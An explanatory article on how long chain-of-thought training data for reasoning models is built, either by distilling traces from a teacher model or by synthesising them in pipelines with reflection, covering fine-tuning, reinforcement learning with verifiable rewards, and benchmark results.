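# Distilled and synthesised long chain-of-thought data for training reasoning models

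## Long chains of thought and the two ways to obtain them

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its chain of thought, or CoT, is the text it writes to work through a problem before giving an answer. Most models before late 2024 wrote short chains of thought, a few lines that went directly from problem to answer. Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known example, often write thousands of tokens. They try an approach, check it, drop it and start again from an earlier point.

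Developers can teach an ordinary model to write long chains of thought by training it on worked examples. Each example, or trace, contains one chain of thought and its answer. Distillation takes traces from a model that already reasons at length. Synthesis builds them from the text of models that do not reason at length, using a pipeline that adds checking and backtracking. The two kinds of trace can look similar, but the models trained on them differ, sometimes by a lot.

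### Length and behaviour

Take a small problem: how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or of 5? A short chain of thought might read:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Six numbers are multiples of both, so the total is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

A long one might read:

> 100 / 3 is 33.3, so there are 33 multiples of 3. There are 20 multiples of 5. That makes 53. Wait, 15 is a multiple of both, so I counted it twice. The same goes for 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. That is six numbers, so 53 − 6 = 47. Let me test the method on a smaller range. Up to 15 it gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. The numbers are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15, which makes seven, so the method works. The answer is 47.

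The second version contains a wrong total, a reflection that identifies the error, and a test on a range small enough to list. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) define long CoT by both its length and behaviour like this, in which the model branches into alternative paths, backtracks when one fails, and finds and corrects its own mistakes.

The survey *Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) defines the contrast more formally by treating reasoning as a sequence of logical steps. In short CoT, the number of steps stays under a low limit, each step leads only to the next, and no step occurs twice. Long CoT relaxes all three conditions, so it can have more steps, branch into several paths and return to earlier points. By this standard, a long text that never branches or returns to an earlier point is not long CoT, while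 the example above shows most of the right behaviour but is too short.

Length and behaviour tend to go together. Chae, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *One Missing Piece for Open-Source Reasoning Models*, found that GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI model, rarely wrote more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning under a plain chain-of-thought prompt. The mathematics traces that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Behaviour is harder to measure than length. Researchers often count words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which is easy to do, but a trace can contain "wait" with no real check after it, and this matters when a pipeline generates traces to a specification.

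### Supervised fine-tuning and rejection sampling

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict each token of a trace from the problem and the tokens before it. For a problem *x* and a trace *y* of *T* tokens, training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to the token that actually comes next. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Surprising tokens therefore dominate. For a model used to brief working, "Wait" after a finished sum is a surprising token.

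The formula does not take into account whether the text is true. The wrong total of 53 is a training target just as much as the right total of 47, so the model learns to write the mistake along with the recovery. SFT also cannot teach a behaviour that the examples leave out. This is partly why ordinary written solutions make poor training material. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that human-written answers often omit explicit reflection and verification.

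Developers usually filter out bad traces by rejection sampling. A model writes several responses to each problem, and the developer keeps only those that pass a check, normally that the final answer matches a known one. Yeo and colleagues drew between 32 and 256 responses per problem. Checking only the final answer takes little compute, but it lets through responses that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Problems that the model never solves contribute no traces.

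### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

SFT is often only the first stage. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model learns from its own attempts. An automatic verifier compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, or runs its code against tests, and returns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two 2024 papers, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3.

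DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows the mechanism. The model writes a group of responses to one problem, 16 in DeepSeek's case. Each response *i* with reward $r_i$ receives an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and the update makes responses with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

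If all 16 responses fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward provides no learning signal for that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a zero-advantage group in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has about a 1.6% chance of producing at least one correct response in a group of 16. RLVR can therefore only strengthen behaviour that the model already sometimes produces.

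DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RLVR alone, starting from a large base model with no SFT stage. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer during training and reflection became more frequent, even though there were no example traces to imitate at this stage. However, DeepSeek says that the base model's pre-training text contained a substantial amount of mathematics and code, and with it many reasoning traces.

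Researchers disagree about how far RLVR can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. They compare pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, with pass@N, the share it solves in at least one of N attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RLVR raised pass@1 but that base models overtook their RLVR-trained versions as N grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at N = 128. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to sample solutions it could already produce, whereas distillation can bring in new reasoning patterns from the teacher.

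*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes pass@N as a measure because it gives credit for right answers reached through faulty reasoning. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained models did better than the base models at every N. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read some of the chains by hand. They found a sound chain for 5 of the 6 hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, but the sample is too small to settle much. Neither side disputes the algebra for a single problem. It is still unclear whether success on easier problems gradually makes harder ones solvable, and the answer surely depends on the starting model. As an extreme example, *The Invisible Leash* (2025) suggests that RLVR seems unlikely to produce advanced reasoning in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019.

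### The cold start

A developer can improve the starting point with a cold start, a round of SFT on long traces before reinforcement learning begins. The traces make checking and backtracking common enough for RLVR to reinforce them. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the aim as instilling basic reasoning patterns without prioritising immediate accuracy, to leave room for later improvement. *Vision-R1* (2025) reports that a version of its image-and-text model trained without a cold start struggled to produce sufficiently long and complex reasoning.

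A few traces may be enough. Cai and colleagues selected 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what each model could solve, fine-tuned on teacher-written traces for them, and then ran RLVR, completing this cycle three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while plain RLVR lowered it by half a point. Their method also controlled the difficulty of the reinforcement learning problems, so the gain cannot be attributed to the traces alone.

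DeepSeek used a cold start for a different reason. R1-Zero already reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek sampled new traces from R1-Zero, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and had its ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them. Human annotators, who preferred a first-person voice, set the style and checked the results. DeepSeek warns that this vivid style mostly reflects its own engineering and is not a sign of human-like intelligence. A cold start can evidently reduce accuracy when the model behind it was already strong. Fine-tuning on these few thousand traces produced a model that scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%.

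### From o1 to R1

The choice between copying long reasoning and constructing it arose from OpenAI's decision to hide o1's raw chain of thought. OpenAI announced the model in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024), reporting that it solved 74% of AIME problems in a single attempt, against 12% for GPT-4o. Users would see only a model-written summary of the reasoning. OpenAI's reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable.

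Other groups could see the results of long reasoning but had little of the text, so some tried to construct it. In October, *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) proposed "journey learning", which trains a model on the whole search for a solution, including wrong turns. The pipeline used tree search to explore many solution paths, then picked a route that included some failures and ended at the correct answer. The tree contained no reflection, so language models examined the earlier steps and wrote the passages that identify an error and change course. A month later, the second part of *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) presented distillation as the cheap and reliable way to get good data.

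Copying became easier as open reasoning models appeared, such as the Qwen team's QwQ-32B-Preview. *RedStar* (2025) describes a long-CoT dataset for which QwQ made ten attempts at each coding problem. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and visible reasoning, along with several smaller models distilled from R1's data. Anyone with enough computing power could now collect long traces from a leading reasoning model. By July, Chae and colleagues described this as the common way to train a new reasoning model.

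They still saw two reasons to keep constructing traces. Researchers who can only copy existing reasoning models depend on whoever makes those models. A construction pipeline also lets the developer decide how long the reasoning should be.

### Distillation, synthesis and the cases between

*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min et al., 2025) names synthesis and distillation as the two primary methods of building long-CoT data. In distillation, the developer collects a reasoning model's traces on a set of problems, usually filters them by rejection sampling, and fine-tunes a student model on those that remain. The reasoning model, called the teacher, determines where reflection occurs in a trace and what the trace says. In synthesis, the pipeline at least partly determines both, as in T1, an early-2025 system whose traces include deliberate trial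 and error.

Many datasets combine the two approaches. Chae and colleagues built their 100,000-trace Long CoT Collection with GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, but they started from 1,000 outlines of o1's reasoning that they collected by hand from the ChatGPT website. They calculated the length of the hidden reasoning by subtracting the tokens in each visible reply from the total that OpenAI's interface reported. GPT-4o wrote similar outlines for new problems and then expanded them step by step. Without the example outlines, its reasoning stayed linear. Yeo and colleagues used an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to write most of each trace, and o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, to write the reflection steps.

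| Traces | What sets the order of steps | What writes the reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled set of Yeo and colleagues | QwQ-32B-Preview | QwQ-32B-Preview |
| Long CoT Collection | GPT-4o, imitating o1's outlines | GPT-4o |
| Constructed set of Yeo and colleagues | Prompts to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | o1-mini |
| Journey learning | Tree search and node selection | Language models asked to find errors |

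R1's cold-start data is another mixed case, since the reasoning came from R1-Zero and much of the wording from DeepSeek-V3. An experiment comparing "distilled" with "synthesised" data therefore tests two particular recipes, and a poor score for one synthesis pipeline is weak evidence against synthesis in general.

### The benchmarks

Most of these comparisons use the same few tests. MATH-500 has 500 competition-level problems from a larger collection called MATH. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is harder, and each answer is a single number. GPQA Diamond contains difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer them as a human baseline. As of late 2026, these tests are no longer hard for the best models, but researchers still use them to compare ways of training small ones.

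AIME scores need particular care because one year's exam has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found that scores on small tests varied by 5 to 15 points when only the random seed changed. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Eight may not be enough. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B scored 42.9, 43.8 and 47.5 on AIME 2024 under three seeds, even though each score was already an average over eight attempts per problem. More runs reduce this noise, but a method that happens to suit two or three of the 30 problems will still look better than it is.

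## Copying the reasoning of a stronger model

Research groups that distil reasoning models differ mostly in which problems and traces they discard, and some of the most careful filtering makes little difference.

### From a pool of problems to a student

Most question pools start with public collections of competition problems. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, with slightly more than half coming from one mathematics collection, NuminaMath. Larger projects add questions written by experts or by language models, as the Ling Team at Inclusion AI did for Ring-1T, a trillion-parameter reasoning model described in *Every Step Evolves* (2025). Developers also prefer problems whose answers a program can check. The second part of *O1 Replication Journey* removed problems that needed a picture, had no labelled answer or required a proof, and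 kept those with numerical answers.

The teacher then generates the traces, and the developer usually applies rejection sampling. When no simple rule could compare a response with the reference answer, DeepSeek had its V3 model judge the response, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek also dropped traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because they were hard to read. But Muennighoff and colleagues kept incorrect traces, because they wanted to capture the reasoning process more than correct solutions. Their automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the final set as correct.

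Difficulty filters remove problems that are too easy to teach much. Muennighoff and colleagues ran two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on every question and dropped any that either model solved. They also favoured longer teacher traces, treating length as a sign of difficulty. A trace can't be too long, though, because it has to fit into the student's training window, which is often about 32,000 tokens.

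Finally, developers remove repeated questions and any that overlap with the benchmarks. The usual test looks for shared runs of words, eight in a row for *s1* and ten for DeepSeek. DeepSeek concedes that a paraphrased test question would get past this check. The *s1* pool shrank as follows:

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Initial pool | 59,029 |
| Failed requests to the teacher removed | 54,116 |
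| Formatting faults removed | 51,581 |
| Questions that either Qwen model solved removed | 24,496 |
| Final selection across 50 subject areas | 1,000 |

The last two steps had an exception. The researchers took 384 of the final 1,000 directly from datasets that they already trusted.

Students are trained with ordinary SFT on long examples. DeepSeek went through its data two or three times, in batches of 64 examples of up to 32,768 tokens each. Its initial learning rate, which sets the size of each update, ranged from 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest student to 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the largest. The Ling Team made three passes and packed examples into sequences of 64,000 tokens. Small datasets need very little computing power. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on the 1,000 *s1* traces took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

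### The first distilled reasoners

The second part of *O1 Replication Journey*, from November 2024, was an early demonstration of this approach. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so the researchers prompted o1 to write out long solutions. They did not publish the full procedure, citing OpenAI's terms of use. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B in two rounds. The first used ordinary solutions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to be longer and more detailed, to adapt the model to this format. The second used tens of thousands of o1-derived traces.

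The student solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, while o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI had released in September, solved 12. The student also used slightly fewer tokens per problem, 8,016 compared with 9,083. A one-problem difference is far too small to rank the two models, but fine-tuning alone had brought an open model level with o1-preview in about two months. The smaller o1-mini did better than both, solving 21. The researchers warned that a distilled student cannot be expected to surpass its teacher, and that a field that relies on copying may stop developing its own methods.

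DeepSeek applied the same idea on a much larger scale in January 2025. Its dataset, as *DeepSeek-R1* describes it, held 804,745 examples:

- about 395,000 in mathematics
- 211,000 in code
- 20,000 in science and logic
- 178,000 general tasks such as writing and translation

The dataset contains roughly 4.3 billion tokens of training text, at an average of 5,355 tokens per sample. The reasoning traces came from an intermediate version of R1, taken after its first round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on this data and did no reinforcement learning on them afterwards.

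On AIME 2024, the four Qwen students scored 28.9% (1.5 billion parameters), 55.5% (7 billion), 69.7% (14 billion) and 72.6% (32 billion). The two students built on Meta's open Llama models scored 50.4% (8 billion) and 70.0% (70 billion). All six beat GPT-4o, which scored 9.3%. On GPQA Diamond, however, the smallest student scored 33.8%, below GPT-4o's 49.9%.

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base of its 32-billion-parameter distilled model, with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, about level with QwQ-32B-Preview but 25.6 points below the distilled model. The distilled model also led by 2.7 points on MATH-500, 7.1 on GPQA Diamond and 17.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

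This is a strong argument for distillation if a developer has access to a good teacher, but it leaves out the compute needed to train that teacher. DeepSeek used about 142,000 chip-hours to train R1-Zero and R1, and 5,000 to create the fine-tuning data. It concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that progress beyond existing models may still need larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

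### Testing the recipe one step at a time

DeepSeek reported one recipe that worked but did not test which parts of it mattered. To find out, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,000 experiments for *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, part of the open project OpenThoughts. For each option at a given step of the recipe, they built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged the score over eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. They kept the best or most scalable option before moving to the next step. R1 was the teacher until the last step, when they compared teachers.

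| Choice | Option | Average score | Alternative | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of code questions | Code-golf puzzles from StackExchange | 38.8 | Weakest source, on database queries | 21.6 |
| Number of code sources mixed | 2 | 41.3 | 16 | 36.4 |
| Filter for mathematics questions | Longest answers from GPT-4.1-mini | 41.9 | Simple text classifier | 35.6 |
| Answers per science question | 16 | 36.2 | 1 | 35.0 |
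| Selection of mathematics answers | Random | 41.6 | Checked by a GPT model | 40.0 |
| Teacher for code | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 |

The standard errors are mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 points, so the differences in the first three rows are reliable and the rest are small. Choosing the questions mattered most. The best mathematics source was largely written by a language model and did about as well as the human-written NuminaMath, so good questions did not have to come from people. Adding more sources did not help, because the added sources were worse and the loss in quality outweighed whatever the student gained from diversity.

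The test of answers per question supports the same conclusion. With the total fixed at 31,600 examples, a student trained on 16 answers to each of about 2,000 questions did no worse than one trained on a single answer to each of 31,600 questions. In mathematics, four answers per question did best and 16 came second. A developer short of good problems can therefore make a dataset 16 times larger by having the teacher answer each problem 16 times.

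Checking answers brought little benefit, which is more surprising given how much effort developers put into it. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter and trained on 31,600 of those that passed. In mathematics, no filter beat random selection. In code and science, a few filters did, but training on all the answers worked about as well as any of them. One possible reason is that a correctness check removes more traces on hard problems, which are the useful ones. The experiment did not test that explanation, and it used a fairly reliable teacher, so it does not justify skipping checks when the teacher is often wrong.

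QwQ-32B was the best teacher, although R1 was the strongest model. R1 scored 9 points higher than QwQ-32B on CodeElo, a programming benchmark, 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on JEEBench, which uses questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. But students of QwQ-32B did better than students of R1 in all three domains, by an average of 1.9 points for code and 2.6 for mathematics. A third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, produced a student that averaged 29.0 and solved almost no coding problems.

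An earlier comparison, *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2025), had favoured R1. It distilled 6,000 examples each from R1 and from QwQ-32B-Preview, the weaker predecessor of QwQ-32B. All four student models scored higher on AIME 2024 when trained on R1's traces, and Qwen2.5-32B scored 66.7% with R1's traces against 46.7% with the preview model's. The two findings are compatible because R1 was much stronger than the preview model (79.8% against 50.0% on AIME), and a gap that wide evidently carries over to the students. When teachers are closer in strength, their benchmark scores are a poor guide to which will teach better.

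### Why the easier traces taught less

If benchmark scores cannot pick the teacher, a natural alternative is to choose the one whose traces the student finds easiest to fit. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found that this can fail badly. In April 2026 they reported results on about 500,000 mathematics problems answered by two teachers of comparable ability, DeepSeek-R1-0528 (an updated R1) and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Both sets of traces covered the same problems, and every trace reached the correct answer. Training loss settled at around 0.2 to 0.3 on the R1 traces and around 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces. Yet the students of gpt-oss did better, as these averages over five mathematics benchmarks show:

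| Student | R1-0528 traces | gpt-oss-120b traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

R1's traces are longer, so its students might have needed more training or more room to finish their answers. Li and colleagues trained two of the students for up to 4,500 steps and raised the output limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens for the three students that could use it, but the gap remained.

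Part of the explanation is arithmetic. In both datasets, most tokens carry out routine steps that a trained student predicts almost perfectly. A small share mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "perhaps", "thus" or "check", and these have a high loss. If a fraction *f* of tokens are turning points, the average loss is

$$\bar{L} = f\,\ell_{\text{turn}} + (1-f)\,\ell_{\text{routine}}$$

Suppose a turning point has a loss of 1.6 and a routine token 0.05. If 10% of tokens are turning points, the average loss is about 0.2, and if 35% are, it is about 0.6, even though the student finds each turn equally hard in both cases. The real figures are similar. After training, the average loss on representative turning words was 1.53 for R1 and 1.78 for gpt-oss, much closer than the overall losses. R1's traces contain more easy tokens, so a low training loss shows that the text is predictable but is little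 guide to how useful it is for training.

R1 and gpt-oss also differ in the kinds of reasoning steps they take. Li and colleagues had another model label each step. In R1's traces, 33.3% of steps proposed a new idea and 62.0% continued the current one, compared with 22.5% and 74.6% for gpt-oss. R1 followed one proposal directly with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. R1 often drops an idea before finding out whether it works, and its students learned to do the same. Some students also returned to dead ends they had already tried.

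Two interventions support this account. The researchers first deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and retrained the students. Scores fell clearly with the gpt-oss traces but hardly changed with R1's, and rose in a few cases, as one would expect if many of R1's steps were redundant. They then ranked R1's traces by the share of steps containing words such as "alternatively" and removed those with the highest share. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 57.4 to 59.6 when it was trained on the less branching half, compared with 56.2 for the more branching half. Length was not the problem, since removing the longest 20% of traces lowered the score to 54.5.

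Branching probably accounts for only part of the gap. Li and colleagues tested filtered sets on two students, and at the standard output limit the best sets recovered about 2 of the 5 points separating the teachers. They did not test filtering on Llama3.1-8B, where the gap was 21 points. With only two teachers, other differences in how the traces are written are also hard to rule out.

### Trimming inside a trace

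A developer can also edit the traces instead of discarding them. Luo and colleagues built a five-step pipeline for this, called DLCoT:

1. It splits a trace into the restatement of the problem, the exploration, the verification and the summary.
2. A language model divides the exploration and verification into separate attempts and checks.
3. The pipeline groups similar attempts and labels each one as correct, incomplete or wrong.
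4. It deletes repeats, keeping at least one attempt from each group.
5. It makes small edits so that the shortened text still reads coherently.

Removing every repeat mostly maintained or improved accuracy. For Qwen2.5-14B trained on R1's traces, the AIME 2024 score rose from 46.7% to 53.3%, while the average response shrank from about 28,500 tokens to 18,800. Its MATH-500 score barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.4%. For Llama3.1-70B trained on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH-500 responses shrank from about 12,700 tokens to 2,900, and accuracy rose by 4.4 points.

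Luo and colleagues also deleted the wrong attempts, leaving only the steps that led to the answer. This mostly made the student models worse. With R1's traces, Qwen2.5-14B's AIME score fell from 53.3% to 40.0%, and with QwQ's it fell from 40.0% to 33.3%. It seems worth keeping a failed attempt that gets corrected, but not a second attempt of the same kind. This fits the results on branching, since R1 tends to add more attempts without more depth.

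The savings in tokens are better established than the gains in accuracy, however. On AIME, removing one or two repeats from R1's traces lowered the same student's score from 46.7% to 38.3%, but removing all of them raised it to 53.3%. It is hard to think of a mechanism that would produce this pattern, and random variation on a 30-problem test would easily do so, even over three runs.

### A thousand traces or a million

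Early in 2025, two groups argued that a very small set of traces could produce most of the improvement in reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% with "budget forcing", which adds the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to end its reasoning, so that it continues. Training on all 59,000 traces gave no substantial gain over the selected 1,000. The selection did matter, since models trained on 1,000 traces drawn at random, or chosen for length or variety alone, scored around 30% lower on AIME on average. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the group later released s1.1, a version that used R1's traces in place of Gemini's.

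In February 2025, Ye, Huang and colleagues reduced the training set to 817 examples in *LIMO*. They started with tens of millions of problems, removed those that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve, and then kept only those that R1 and other strong models often failed. The solutions came from both people and models. The researchers read them to work out what made a solution good, then used rules and a language model to select which to keep. The same Qwen student scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 after training on these examples, compared with 50.2% after training on OpenThoughts-114k, an earlier set of 114,000 R1 traces.

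They also tested what the examples need to contain. With the same 500 problems, a student model trained on the solutions they rated best scored about 15 points higher on AIME than one trained on those they rated worst. The best solutions explained the important steps and included checks of the work. When R1 wrote all the solutions, a student trained on 500 past AIME problems scored about 16 points higher than one trained on 500 easy problems.

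Ye and colleagues concluded that the student already has the knowledge and needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the 1,000-trace result. The best evidence for it is that Qwen1.5-32B-Chat scored only 10.0% on AIME after Ye and colleagues trained it on their 817 examples. That model has the same size and architecture as the Qwen2.5 model but had weaker pre-training, especially in mathematics and code.

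The claim that using less data improves results is weaker. OpenThoughts-114k also covers code, science and puzzles, while Ye and colleagues tested mostly mathematics. The student they trained on OpenThoughts-114k fell below its own starting point on GPQA, from 48.0% to 42.9%, and on a set of primary-school problems, from 56.7% to 39.0%. Training on large sets of R1 traces does not normally lower scores like this, so something may have gone wrong in that run. The two groups' results are also hard to compare exactly, because one measured Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 26.7% before further training and the other measured it at 16.5% on the same AIME. Training on 817 examples takes little compute, but finding them meant running strong reasoning models on a huge pool of problems.

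DeepSeek's 800,000 examples had taken a model of the same size to 72.6%. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged this and left open whether 1,000 examples could ever match it. The clearest comparison since then is by Guha and colleagues, who fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model separately on s1.1, LIMO and several large sets. Their own data did best at every size they tried, and scores rose steadily as they added more. Their final set, OpenThoughts3, has 1.2 million examples but only about 75,000 different questions. A student trained on it, with QwQ-32B as the teacher, scored 53.3% on AIME 2025. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, which started from a different Qwen model, scored 38.0%.

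More traces therefore help if the questions and the teacher are good. A few hundred can elicit long reasoning from a knowledgeable 32-billion-parameter model, but smaller models have less knowledge to draw on, and some learn badly from long traces. A larger dataset also doesn't make up for poor selection. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B learned more from a well-chosen 250,000 of R1's traces than from the full 500,000.

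## Building traces that contain reflection

An ordinary model usually writes a solution straight through, so a construction pipeline has to supply both a mistake and the text that identifies it. Some pipelines collect real mistakes from models and add corrections afterwards. Others prompt a model to check its work at set points, or show it examples of long reasoning to imitate.

### Merging right and wrong attempts

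T1's cold-start traces begin as separate answers to the same problem. Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *T1*, set aside about 12,000 problems from public mathematics collections and built the traces in five steps:

1. Several language models attempt the problem.
2. A comparison with the known answer labels each attempt right or wrong.
3. A language model comments on each attempt. If the attempt is wrong, the comment identifies the error and its cause. If it is right, the comment verifies the conclusion.
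4. A language model merges the attempts and comments into one text that leads from the failures to the correct answer.
5. A language model rewrites the merged text.

To see what each step contributes, take an invented problem: how many two-digit numbers have digits that add up to 9? The first three steps might produce this:

| Attempt | Answer | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| The pairs are 1 and 8, 2 and 7, 3 and 6, and 4 and 5. Each works in either order. | 8 (wrong) | Leaves out 0 and 9, because the list of pairs starts at 1. |
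| The first digit can be anything from 0 to 9, and it fixes the second. | 10 (wrong) | Counts 09, which is not a two-digit number. |
| The first digit can be anything from 1 to 9, and it fixes the second. | 9 (right) | The two-digit multiples of 9 run from 18 to 99. There are ten, and only 99 has a different digit sum. |

A poor merge of these would read like a marking sheet:

> The first approach gives 8, but it leaves out 90. The second gives 10, but it includes 09. The third gives the correct answer, 9.

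Hou and colleagues found that some of their merged texts did just list different approaches and then present the correct solution. They added the fifth step to fix this. A rewritten trace might be:

> The pairs are 1 and 8, 2 and 7, 3 and 6, and 4 and 5. Each works in either order, so that makes 8 numbers. Did I miss a pair? 0 and 9 also add up to 9, which would make 10. But 09 is not a two-digit number, so only 90 counts and the total is 9. Let me check this another way. Every number with this digit sum is a multiple of 9. The two-digit multiples run from 18 to 99, which is ten numbers, and 99 is the only one with a different digit sum. That leaves 9.

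Here each doubt follows from the step before it, so a student model has some chance of learning when to check. The mistakes are also realistic, because models made them while trying to solve the problem. The way they are found is less realistic, because the commenting model worked from attempts already labelled right or wrong, whereas a reasoning model has to detect errors without such a label.

In describing T1's pipeline, Hou and colleagues do not name the models that did each job. They say only that they did not rely on long traces distilled directly from a reasoning model.

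In *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write all the traces for about 10,000 problems, then trained the same model on them. Each trace has four parts: a first answer, a transition that assesses it, a second answer and a summary that settles on a result. The model wrote both answers before the transition between them, because when it wrote the parts in order it often lost track of the context or departed from its instructions. Liu and colleagues stopped at two answers because longer chains were hard to build this way, and they acknowledge that two are too few for problems as deep as those on AIME.

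They then sorted the traces by whether each answer was correct. The most useful traces go from wrong to right, but a model trained only on those might learn to make mistakes so that it can correct them. Liu and colleagues therefore balanced the set so that half the traces start with a correct answer. For example, with 1,000 wrong-to-right traces and 200 right-to-wrong ones, they would add 800 in which both answers are right. Right-to-wrong traces are poor examples, so the pipeline uses different rules to assemble each type instead of simply joining the four parts.

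The training objective also differs from ordinary SFT. For a problem *x*, first answer *A*, transition *R*, second answer *B* and summary *S*, training maximises

$$\log p(R \mid x, A) + \log p(B \mid x, A, R) + \log p(S \mid x, A, R, B)$$

The first answer appears only as context, and the model is not trained to predict it, so the model learns to respond to mistakes without learning to write them.

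The second phase uses rejection sampling to collect more traces from the fine-tuned model on about 5,000 other problems. Because ordinary rejection sampling favours easy problems, Liu and colleagues give unsolved problems more attempts in each successive round, for example 2, then 10, then 100. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem per attempt, the first two attempts will produce a correct response about 10% of the time, and all 112 will do so 99.7% of the time. They keep only correct responses of medium length, to avoid incomplete or repetitive reasoning. They then add a short label to each problem to show which phase its trace came from, and retrain the original model on both sets.

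### Turning a search tree into one text

T1 and the dual-phase method start from complete answers, which may have little in common. A search tree can branch in the middle of a solution, so a failed attempt and a successful one can share their first steps. In *O1 Replication Journey*, the root of the tree is the problem, each branch is a possible next step, and each leaf is a right or wrong conclusion. *O1 Replication Journey* uses the term "shortcut learning" for conventional training on only a direct path from the root to a right leaf. In journey learning, the training path also visits some of the wrong leaves.

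For the digit problem, a small part of the tree might look like this:

- List the pairs of digits that add up to 9
  - Start the pairs at 1, which gives 8 (wrong)
  - Start the pairs at 0 and exclude 09, which gives 9 (right)

A journey through the tree goes to the wrong leaf, returns to the list of pairs and then takes the other branch. The tree provides the text for every step except the return, which a language model has to write. Unlike a set of unrelated answers, though, the tree shows exactly where to return to.

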